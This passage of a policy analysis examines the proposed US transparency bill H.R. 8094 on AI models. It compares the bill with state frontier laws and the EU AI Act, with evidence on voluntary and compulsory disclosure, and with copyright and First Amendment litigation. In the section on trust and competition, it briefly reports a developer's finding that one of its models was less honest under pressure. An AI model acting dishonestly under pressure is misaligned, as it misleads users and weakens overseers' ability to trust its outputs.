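| New York RAISE Act | As in California's SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California's SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
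| Illinois SB 315 | As in California's SB 53 | As in California's SB 53, plus an annual audit report | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with further duties above 10^25 operations | Summary of training content | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

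The bill's maximum penalty starts lower than those in the state frontier laws, but it grows with each day of a violation. If a developer knowingly left out one required document, the maximum under H.R. 8094 would pass $1 million on the nineteenth day. The EU's maximum is much higher, at $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. Under H.R. 8094, the maximum for one missing document would take about fifteen and a half years to reach that amount.

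The state frontier laws let developers redact trade secrets but require them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can check what they removed. H.R. 8094 has neither provision. Adding both would answer one of developers' likely objections and make improper redactions easier to detect.

### An example: a model released in 2027

Suppose a US developer with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a new chatbot model using 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it across the United States and the EU on 1 September 2027. By that date, the developer must have published its California data summary, its EU training summary and a transparency report for the three states. It must also have registered in New York and Illinois.

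H.R. 8094 would probably not apply yet. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, as the earlier timetable assumes, developers' duties would begin on 30 May 2028. If the developer still offered the model then, it would presumably have to make disclosures about it, because the bill covers a model's whole life cycle. The table shows what would be new.

| Item in the bill | What the developer already has to disclose | What the bill would add |
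|---|---|---|
| 1. Data sources and collection during use | Data sources (California, EU); whether it trained on users' data (EU) | Whether and how it keeps data from users' conversations |
| 2. Size and composition | Approximate size and types of data (California, EU) | Types of demographic information |
| 3. Data governance | Cleaning and processing (California); respect for copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content (EU) | Any other procedures the FTC specified |
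| 4. Purposes, risks, versions, incidents | Intended uses, release date and catastrophic risks (the three states) | Everyday limits and risks; past edits; procedures for less serious incidents |
| 5. Languages | Supported languages (the three states) | Nothing |
| 6. Alignment with a framework or specification | Use of national and international standards in managing catastrophic risk (California, New York) | How far its efforts extend to the model's general behaviour |
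| 7. Tests and precautions | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments (the three states) | Results on standard tests; precautions on subjects such as health, loans and hiring |
| 8. Computing power | Nothing in public; training compute to EU regulators on request | A figure for training and operation, which the FTC could make public |

For this developer, the bill would mainly add items 7 and 8 and the parts of item 4 on everyday risks. These matter more to a hospital or bank choosing a model than to someone worried about a catastrophe. The new information on users' data might already be in the company's privacy policy, because EU privacy law requires companies to tell people how long they keep personal data or how they decide how long to keep it. The bill would put that information with the other facts about the model, where users could compare it with rival products.

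Most of the repetition would add little work for the developer. California, New York and Illinois all accept a system card in place of a separate transparency report, and H.R. 8094 would require the FTC to offer a similar option. If the FTC accepted it, one document could meet many of the requirements of the bill and the three state laws. The developer would have to plan when to publish it, because the states allow publication on the day of release, which might be too late under the bill.

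The bill would change more for a smaller developer. Suppose a company with $50 million in annual revenue released a model with 12 million monthly users that took 10^25 operations to train. The three frontier laws would not apply to the company, though California would require a summary of its datasets. H.R. 8094 would also require it to report test results and the model's everyday risks, which no existing American AI law would require of the company.

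### Would the bill override state law?

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can override state laws by including a preemption clause in a federal law. The federal children's online privacy law has such a clause, which bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with the federal rules. Without one, a court can still find a state law invalid if Congress left no room for the states in that field, if a company could not obey both laws, or if the state law would seriously obstruct the federal one.

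H.R. 8094, as introduced, has no preemption clause, so it would most likely add federal requirements to the state ones rather than replace them. A developer could comply with both the bill and the state laws by publishing everything they require. The bill also leaves room for state law because it doesn't cover incident reports, audits or whistleblowers.

The bill also has no savings clause, which would expressly preserve state law. A company could therefore argue in court that a particular state duty conflicts with the Act. For instance, the developer of a fully open-source model might argue that Congress wanted to free such models from disclosure and that AB 2013 frustrates this aim. That argument is fairly weak, because the bill's exemption for these models applies only to the FTC's regulations. A savings clause would remove most of the doubt.

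The state laws allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements, but H.R. 8094 would not meet their conditions. California and New York can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting law instead of their own if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. The bill would only require developers to describe their procedures for handling incidents, so neither state could accept it as a substitute. Illinois would let a federal law replace its entire Act, but only if that law required independent audits as well as incident reports.

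### Industry's wish for one national standard

Many AI companies want one national standard instead of a different law in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging "patchwork". That word fits state AI law as a whole better than it fits the three frontier laws, which share most of their text. A developer that reports every critical incident within 72 hours of first having reason to believe it happened will also meet California's 15-day deadline. It can publish the same framework in every state.

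OpenAI and Anthropic have supported state laws while asking for a federal one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although it had long advocated a federal framework. Both companies supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously and had five opponents in the Senate, all Republicans, according to the Daily Herald. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. He presented cooperation between states as a substitute for federal action.

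The laws may become less similar. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If New York adopted such limits and other states chose different ones, a company could no longer satisfy every state with one set of documents, and H.R. 8094 would not prevent this.

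Congress could add a preemption clause, as several rival bills do, but its effect would depend on its scope. A clause overriding all state laws on foundation models would cancel the duties to report incidents, publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, and H.R. 8094 would not replace them. A clause limited to training data would mainly displace AB 2013. The FTC's rules would require most of the same information, but developers would no longer have to disclose whether their data includes copyrighted material or whether they paid for it.

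### The White House order and framework

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted that Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act just over a week after the order.

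Two parts of the order relate directly to H.R. 8094. One required the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The administration was therefore open to federal disclosure rules, at least as a replacement for state ones. If both that standard and the bill took effect, developers might have to report to two federal agencies unless the agencies coordinated their rules.

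The other part told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. xAI has argued in court that AB 2013 does this. The First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states, so a ruling that a state cannot require a summary of training data would also threaten item 1 of the federal bill.

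In March 2026, shortly before Beyer introduced the bill, the White House published a legislative framework for AI. The White House recommended that Congress set a national standard to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. States would keep their general powers to protect children and prevent fraud, and could still decide how their own agencies use AI. The White House also advised Congress to rely on existing agencies to regulate AI rather than create a new federal body.

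H.R. 8094 follows the advice on agencies by giving the work to the FTC, but it departs from the main recommendation because it would leave every state law in place and add federal duties on top. The sponsors could bring it closer by adding preemption. If that clause were as broad as the White House wants, though, the bill would need much more on severe risks to keep the protections that California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

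## Has compulsory or voluntary disclosure worked so far?

The case for H.R. 8094 rests on the assumptions that developers tell the public too little unless a law makes them, and that disclosure changes what users and companies do. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly strong. Most large developers volunteer very little about their training data and computing power, and a European rule backed by fines has produced many more documents, though mostly vague ones. The evidence for the second is much weaker, and most of it comes from food, restaurants and home loans rather than AI.

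### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores AI companies on what they make public. An early version supplied the 100 indicators used to assess Beyer's 2023 bill. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on one leading model each. A company gets one point for each of 100 pieces of information that it discloses in enough detail. Thirty-four of these concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

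The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team collected public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then correct its report or publish more information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

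The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generator company, tied for last at 14 each. The table shows the percentage of points that some of the companies earned in the four areas closest to the bill's main items.

| Company and model | Data sources and collection | Data size and composition | Computing power | Risks |
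|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 20% |
| Meta Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 20% |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| xAI Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 32% |

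Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for disclosing the size and composition of their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in the final training run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model than those in the index, also disclosed least about data composition and computing power.

IBM's score shows that a company can publish this information and stay in business, but IBM may have less to lose than its rivals. IBM put the cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, which is small for this industry. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. They suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage.

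Companies can also stop disclosing information they once volunteered. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10^23 operations, and it estimated the energy used and carbon emitted. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model, although its overall transparency score was among the highest.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. That fall is weak evidence of declining openness because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. The drop in participation is better evidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

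The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index is some evidence that outside pressure can work without a law. It was the first edition to ask companies for reports, and companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each. However, these disclosures depended on the companies' goodwill, and half as many submitted reports the following year.

The index has important limits. It gives companies credit for publishing information without checking whether it is true, and disclosing water use counts as much as disclosing the size of the training data. The researchers also have a stake in the subject, since their work fed into the 2023 bill and one of the index's leaders helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Still, the index is a useful baseline for voluntary disclosure because the models it covers date from before California's disclosure laws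 took effect.

### What system cards leave out

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about how they tested them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies released results on their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out, and three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. The researchers point out that good test results help sell a model, while a frank account of its risks could be used against the company in court.

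No company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was in its training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill being tested. Item 7 of H.R. 8094 would require developers to publish test results, but not the overlap between tests and training data. The FTC could require developers to disclose that overlap as part of reporting a result. Without it, readers would have trouble knowing how much the published scores mean.

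Cards often omit basic facts about the model too. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on disclosing their model's size, design and parent models. The bill would not clearly require companies to disclose a model's size or design either.

Developers tend to describe their training data briefly. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, an analysis by the European think tank Open Future, quotes the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which lists data that Google acquires or generates in its business, data from its workforce and AI-generated data. Like Anthropic's card, it gives the kinds of source but not how much data came from each.

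Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data expected by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. If the FTC required that account for a model to count as "fully open-source," none of the 16 would qualify for the bill's exemption.

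### What companies published in California

California's AB 2013 has required summaries of training data since January 2026, and the first ones were short. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) reviewed those posted by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI listed broad kinds of source, such as public data, data from partners, users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every point in the law. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three summaries was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train models.

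That analysis is based on a reading of three documents in the law's first weeks, without a formal scoring system. But even a few early documents may influence later ones. The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that OpenAI's short summary touches on all 12 categories in the law, and that many developers seemed to be waiting for the large companies to publish first. Goodwin expected those developers to base their own summaries on the large companies' examples.

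Google's statement shows how a company can comply without telling readers much. Google says that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal or consumer information. This is probably true of nearly every large model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The statement also covers Google's other services, so Gemini users learn nothing specific to Gemini.

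Part of the vagueness comes from the law itself. Shen and colleagues report that the California bill first required "a description" of the datasets, which became "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility. A later amendment let developers give ranges instead of the number of data points. The wording of H.R. 8094 is already similarly loose, and companies could press for less detail again during the FTC's rulemaking.

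### What companies published in Europe

The EU's rule on training summaries is a better test of compulsory disclosure because it comes with a standard template and large fines, and outside researchers have graded the results. The power to fine took effect in August 2026, a year after the duty to publish, which also allows a rough comparison of disclosure before and after.

Most of the leading developers published no training data summaries for months. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported finding none from companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. It reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and all passed except the one for Microsoft's Phi model. Shortly before the fines began, the blogger Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers. OpenAI and Google had each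 filed one, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not.

The number then rose quickly. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after the power to fine took effect. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December. In August the lab could find only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries.

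The threat of fines is the most likely reason for much of this increase, but it can't explain all of it. Companies also released new models during the autumn, and the researchers may have become better at finding summaries. Microsoft accounts for 12 of the 16 summaries that the researchers have found but not yet graded, and several of those 12 are for old models.

The quality of the summaries is less encouraging. The group grades each one from A+ to F, separately for transparency and usefulness, using a method from its peer-reviewed paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The table shows how many of the 64 summaries the group has assessed received each grade.

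| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

All six OpenAI summaries on the list, including the seven-page one for GPT-6 Astra described earlier, received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. All eight of Anthropic's also got a D+ for usefulness, and no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI got higher than a C+ on either measure. The best grades mostly went to small or publicly funded European developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which suggests that cost isn't the main obstacle to a good summary. But the Swiss project had already released its data, so it gave up nothing by summarising it.

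The August review describes what the weaker summaries lack. Under the template, providers should list the websites they copied from, but none had named specific ones. Many said they used Common Crawl without saying which version, so outsiders can't tell which pages a model was trained on. Mistral did not name its web crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, without making clear whether it had used them for the model in question.

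The summaries were also hard to find. Some were on legal or help pages, several clicks away from the model's other documentation. The group still lists 46 models whose summaries it believes are missing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls this list preliminary, and some companies may have intended one summary to cover several models. H.R. 8094 would have the FTC run a central website, which would make it much easier to see who had published what.

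The missing summaries include those for four models from IBM and two from Writer, the two companies with the highest scores in the 2025 index. The companies may have published the information in another form, stopped publishing it, or put the summaries where the researchers didn't look. Whatever the reason, a company's openness in a voluntary survey does not reliably predict whether it will complete a compulsory form.

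The EU has only begun to enforce its rules. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright, cybersecurity and safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. So far, the threat of fines far larger than those in H.R. 8094 has mainly produced more summaries of middling quality. If the summaries improve over the next year, that would suggest persistent enforcement can get companies to add detail.

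### Does disclosure change what people and companies do?

Shen and colleagues argue that a disclosure can change behaviour only if readers understand it, have alternatives, and press companies to improve their practices rather than their wording. They base this on research in other fields and did not measure how AI users behave. The transparency index and the Dublin grades also cover only what companies publish, so they don't show whether anyone chose a different model because of it.

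Disclosures can be too hard to understand. Home loan borrowers in the United States can face as many as 50 disclosure forms, and Shen and colleagues report that the forms overwhelm people and have not curbed predatory lending. A complete account of a model's training data could be just as hard to absorb. Lack of choice may be a bigger problem for AI. If every model that writes news stories well was trained on copyrighted articles, a user who objects to this has no alternative.

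Restaurant hygiene grades are the classic example of a disclosure that seemed to work, but later research challenged the evidence that they reduced illness. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display. In 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared hospital admissions there with those in the rest of California and estimated that the grades had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues repeated the analysis with more data and found that the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop in illness.

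The evidence for food labels is better. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined the results of 60 studies in 2019 and found that labelling reduced people's energy intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%. Labelling also seemed to affect manufacturers. Artificial trans fat in products fell by 64.3%, although very few studies measured this. A disclosure could therefore be worthwhile even if few people read it, as long as companies change what they sell to avoid publishing a bad number.

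This is encouraging for the parts of H.R. 8094 that would produce comparable numbers, such as results on standard tests, but less relevant to written summaries of training data. A gram of fat is the same on every packet, and a shopper can usually choose another product from the same shelf. There is no agreed measure of good training data, and companies can describe theirs in whatever terms suit them.

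Companies may also respond to a disclosure rule in ways lawmakers did not intend. After the United States began requiring food labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much sesame than too little. This left people with the allergy fewer products to choose from. An AI developer could similarly declare that all its models may contain personal or copyrighted data, whether or not each one does.

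### Who could use the information?

Business customers are the readers most likely to act on disclosures. A hospital or bank that builds a service on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and it has staff who can read technical documents. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. IBM advertises its openness. This fits the idea that companies disclose more when their buyers ask for it, but it doesn't prove that customers caused the difference, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

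Researchers already use the disclosures, as the Dublin grades show. They can also explain them to people who would never read a system card, and Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules with such intermediaries in mind. The bill's machine-readable files would help with this. For some questions, though, a summary would not be enough. To check whether a model's data represents the population, for example, researchers would need all of the data or a large random sample of it.

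The most useful disclosure for copyright owners would let them check whether a particular book or article is in the training data. Shen and colleagues found no existing policy that requires this, and H.R. 8094 would not require it either. Even such a check would leave some doubt, because a model can reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it. At present, a lawsuit can reveal more than any of these disclosure laws. In a case against OpenAI, a court allowed copyright owners to inspect the training data itself.

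Ordinary users face the most obstacles to using disclosures. In December 2025, four senators from both parties wrote to eight AI companies about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. According to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), the senators called model and system cards the closest thing to nutrition labels for AI and wanted better ones to help families and teachers make informed decisions. The letter contains no evidence that families read these cards. A parent would probably get more from a short page of test results on conversations with minors, which item 7 of the bill could provide.

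Users would learn little about a model's bias, one of the sponsors' main concerns, from information about its training data. Shen and colleagues explain that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can give more weight to groups that are rare in its data, or introduce a bias later in training. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats loan applicants fairly would learn more by testing its answers about loans.

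Regulators could use a disclosure even if nobody else read it, because they could hold the company to what it said. Its value to them depends on whether they can check it, and checks on food labels have been weak. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products in a random sample misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about training data are much harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure, so the FTC might have to rely on complaints from insiders, such as data suppliers or the workers who label the data.

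## What are the arguments for and against the bill?

Most supporters of the bill start from public distrust of AI. Bloomberg Government cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI only sometimes or hardly ever. Supporters argue that people would have better reasons to trust or avoid a model if developers had to disclose how they built and tested it. Critics answer that the disclosure requirements would mainly help people sue developers, or that the requirements are unconstitutional. Some AI safety groups object instead that the bill is too weak, because a developer could still release a dangerous model as long as it described the model accurately.

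### Trust and competition

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the three groups that endorsed the bill, told Bloomberg Government that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safety, privacy and safeguards. He assumes that buyers can compare models and will choose the better one. For example, if published results showed that one model gave wrong answers to medical questions twice as often as another, a hospital would buy the more accurate model, and the developer of the less accurate one would have a commercial reason to improve it.

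This works only if both developers ran the same test. Unless the FTC named particular benchmarks, developers could choose their own, and each would have good reason to pick the ones its model did well on. There is also little evidence so far that AI buyers act on disclosures, although food companies have changed their products in response to labelling rules.

Jacobs goes further than MacKenzie and expects disclosure to build trust in AI generally, but it could also reduce trust. A customer who read Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models might switch to a rival whose developer had published nothing about honesty, even if the rival's model was worse. Companies that disclose voluntarily can therefore lose customers for being frank. A law would reduce this problem by making every large developer report, but would eliminate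 it only if they all had to report on the same things. Beyer's aim of helping users decide when to trust a model is easier to meet, because a disclosure that puts users off a poor model still helps them decide.

### One federal format

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, argues for the bill. OpenAI, Google and other large developers already publish safety frameworks and some documentation, and she told Bloomberg Government that the bill would clarify and standardise this work at the federal level. She rejects the idea that transparency is an "additional burden", because she thinks AI won't get far without it.

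The main risk is that companies could treat an official format as a maximum. A developer that now publishes 200 pages could cut its document back to the eight items and still comply. Something similar may have happened under California's AB 2013, where smaller developers seemed to be waiting to copy the large companies' summaries. The bill's annual reviews would let the FTC raise the standard if companies did cut back.

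Liz O'Bagy, director of federal policy at TechNet, a leading industry group, said its members back federal transparency regulations that foster public trust and accelerate innovation, but she did not endorse H.R. 8094 in that statement. Industry mainly wants federal rules to replace state rules, and the bill as introduced would add to the state rules, so TechNet could support federal disclosure and still oppose this version of the bill. Akanksha Ray of Credo AI, a startup that helps businesses adopt AI responsibly, was more supportive and called the bill a "positive addition to a national framework". Her company's work would probably be easier if developers had to publish more about their models.

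### What artists, performers and patients would gain

Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says that artists and creators have very limited insight into training data and that the bill would help them. The office doesn't explain why Mental Health America and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, but the bill's text suggests what each would gain.

The summary of data sources is the useful part for SAG-AFTRA. Training data can include films, audiobooks and recordings of voices. If a developer disclosed that it had licensed a particular studio's archive, the union could check whether its members' contracts allowed this and could ask for payment in the next round of bargaining. A summary that mentioned only "licensed video" would be almost useless to the union. An actor could not find out from either summary whether a model had been trained on a particular performance.

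Individual artists would have the same difficulty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on one of her drawings. California's summaries may give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. The dates can also be confusing. According to OpenAI's California summary, the company began collecting data around 2018, but its European summary for GPT-6 Astra dates that model's data from about March 2013. An illustrator who took a drawing off the web in 2016 could reach opposite conclusions from the two documents. H.R. 8094 wouldn't resolve this, because it would require disclosure of the date when a model's knowledge ends but not the date when collection began.

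Mental Health America would gain most from the rules on users' conversations and health questions. Someone who tells a chatbot about their depression could find out whether the company keeps the conversation. Developers would also have to describe their models' precautions for health questions and for information about minors. The bill doesn't mention suicide or self-harm, so the FTC would have to ask for those subjects specifically.

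A group of AI researchers and policy organisations makes a broader case for training-data disclosure in a court brief defending AB 2013. They argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, because secrecy can hide personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and test questions that the model has already seen, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This is a good argument for naming datasets. If outside researchers have found illegal images in a public dataset, people can tell which models were trained on it when developers name the dataset, but not when they write only "publicly available images".

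### Would the bill lead to more lawsuits?

Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation sees the bill mainly as a source of new lawsuits and thinks it runs counter to the White House's goals. That conflict is only partial, since the White House framework also asks Congress to protect creators. Only the FTC could enforce the bill, so people bringing any new private lawsuits would have to sue under other laws and use the disclosures as evidence.

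Copyright is the most likely of those laws. Copyright owners have sued OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta over the companies' training data. These owners can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, the court issued an order in September 2024 to protect OpenAI's training data from wider disclosure. xAI now cites that order as proof that such data is a trade secret. The table compares discovery with the summary that H.R. 8094 would require.

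| | Summary under the bill | Discovery in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Anyone, unless the FTC keeps it confidential | The other side's lawyers and experts, often under a secrecy order |
| When | Before the model's commercial release | After someone has sued, and often only after a judge has let the claims proceed |
| Level of detail | Sources and methods of collection | Potentially the training data itself and internal messages |
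| Can it show that a particular book was used? | Only if it names a dataset with known contents | Often |

The summary would mainly help copyright owners who are still deciding whether to sue, and would add very little for those who already have. A novelist who sues must give a court some factual basis for believing that the developer copied her book. If the summary names a dataset whose list of titles is public, she can check the list for her book.

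How a developer obtained its data can matter more than which data it used. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge found that training a model on books was fair use, meaning a lawful use without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. H.R. 8094 would require a summary of "how training data is collected", so a developer that disclosed downloads from a pirate site could face a similar claim. A developer that bought or licensed its books would face a much lower risk.

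The disclosures could also help developers in court. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and many courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. A developer could argue that the three years began for everyone whose work was in a dataset when a public summary named that dataset.

A second indirect route is state consumer law. California lets people sue over an unlawful business practice that cost them money, and they can sometimes base the suit on a breach of a federal law that they could not enforce directly. A business that paid for a model because of a false disclosure might try this. The developer would argue that Congress meant to leave enforcement to the FTC. The bill doesn't address whether such suits are allowed, but Congress could settle that by adding one sentence.

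Levine is therefore probably right that a detailed disclosure rule would produce some additional lawsuits. Whether that would be bad depends on who deserves to win them. If a developer infringed copyright, the bill would only help the owner enforce an existing right, but a developer whose use was lawful could still spend millions proving it.

H.R. 8094 avoids a more serious practical objection raised against California's proposed AB 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that no developer could comply, because the necessary information often doesn't exist. Nobody keeps a complete register of who owns every photograph and blog post on the web, but a developer can describe where it got its data without one.

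### xAI's case against California

The constitutional objections to compulsory disclosure are already before a court. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company published a short summary of its training data the next day, but argued that the law might require more. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, to stop California from enforcing the law against the company during the case. It claimed that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow.

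Judge Bernal refused to grant xAI temporary relief on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The lower court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, and developers must still publish their summaries. Because the appeal concerns only temporary relief, xAI could lose the appeal and still win the case.

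*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) opens with H.R. 8094 as an example of the laws that a Ninth Circuit ruling could affect. The ruling would not bind courts elsewhere, so a developer could challenge the federal rules in another region. Judges there would probably still take the ruling's reasoning seriously, since few courts have considered how First Amendment principles apply to AI.

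### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply one of three tests to a law that makes a company publish information, and the choice of test often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the tests as follows:

| Test | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
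| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Most disclosure laws survive |

The second and third tests are named after Supreme Court cases and apply only to commercial speech. Advertising is the standard example, and judges disagree about how much other speech counts as commercial.

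xAI wants strict scrutiny. It also argues that AB 2013 should fail under any test, because consumers care about how well a model performs and only competitors have the expertise to make use of facts about datasets. Judge Bernal disagreed. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Someone might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model had trained on certain medical data before relying on it. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of such information, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

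But Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and said that evidence might later show that the summaries are of limited use or that the law is broader than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, of winning on this claim. The summaries published so far are poor, which could help xAI, because vaguer summaries make it harder for California to show that they advance consumers' interests.

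California's supporters want the appeals court to use *Zauderer*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and groups joined, compares AB 2013 to a rule requiring ingredient labels. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports California and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about products. xAI's side can argue that the state's power to demand information has no obvious limit. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where that power would end.

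H.R. 8094 would be easier to defend than AB 2013 in one respect, because it would require results on standard tests as well as facts about data. xAI says consumers want information much like these test results, and it already publishes some, including results from tests for political bias.

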